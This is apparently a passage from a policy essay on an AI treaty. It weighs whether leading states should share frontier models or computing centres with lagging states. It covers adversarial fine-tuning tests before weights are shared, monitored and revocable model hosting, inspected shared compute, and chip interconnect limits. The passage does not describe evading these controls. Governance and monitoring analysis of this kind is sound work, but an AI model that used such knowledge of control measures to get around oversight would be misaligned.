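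Stauffacher's main reply is that countries do not need frontier models, because adapting existing ones to local languages, laws, farming and health care gives most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. If he is right, leading states can be generous with models that are already public, which adds little danger. His reply is good for now but gets weaker with time, because in two years people will want to adapt today's frontier models, and better methods may by then get more out of them than their developers could.

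Treaty drafters could therefore apply the same test to models shared under an access commitment as to products. Before a developer or government shared a model's weights, testers would train it further, as a malicious user might, and check it against the fixed standard. A model that stayed below the standard could be open to everyone. A more dangerous one could run only on monitored servers, and its home government could cut off the service. A lagging state would get either permanent access to a weaker model or revocable access to a stronger one, and the treaty should specify which.

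Computing centres can also come with conditions. One shared centre is easier to inspect than twenty national ones, and its member governments would monitor each other. The draft superintelligence treaty lets inspectors limit the connections between chips so that a site can run models but not train large ones. Scholefield and colleagues caution that controls built into chips need more research, and that owners might have to modify or replace chips already in use.

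Concentrating chips also creates risks for lagging states. Stauffacher reports that attacks on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. He concludes that countries need computing spread across their own territory or region. The draft treaty would instead require countries to gather chips in few enough places for inspectors to watch. A country could serve its hospitals and banks from several small sites that only run models, and use the shared centre for training, but only if the limits on connections can be trusted.

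Another reply is that withholding access is also dangerous. A state that gets nothing from the treaty can stay outside it, use whatever open models others release, and host companies that want to avoid inspections. This is a good reason to offer such states something, but not necessarily frontier models. In Stafford and colleagues' model, helping a laggard get halfway to the frontier can raise the risk.

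Much of what the poorest states lack is not dangerous. Stauffacher lists reliable electricity, internet connections, trained staff and datasets in local languages. He notes that about a third of humanity is still offline and that donated hardware achieves nothing without power and engineers. A rural power line or a Hausa speech dataset can't be turned into a frontier model, so leading states could provide these early and without inspections. Lagging governments may answer that donors promised them electricity and internet access long before anyone proposed an AI treaty, and they would want money beyond the existing aid budget before counting this help as payment for new duties.
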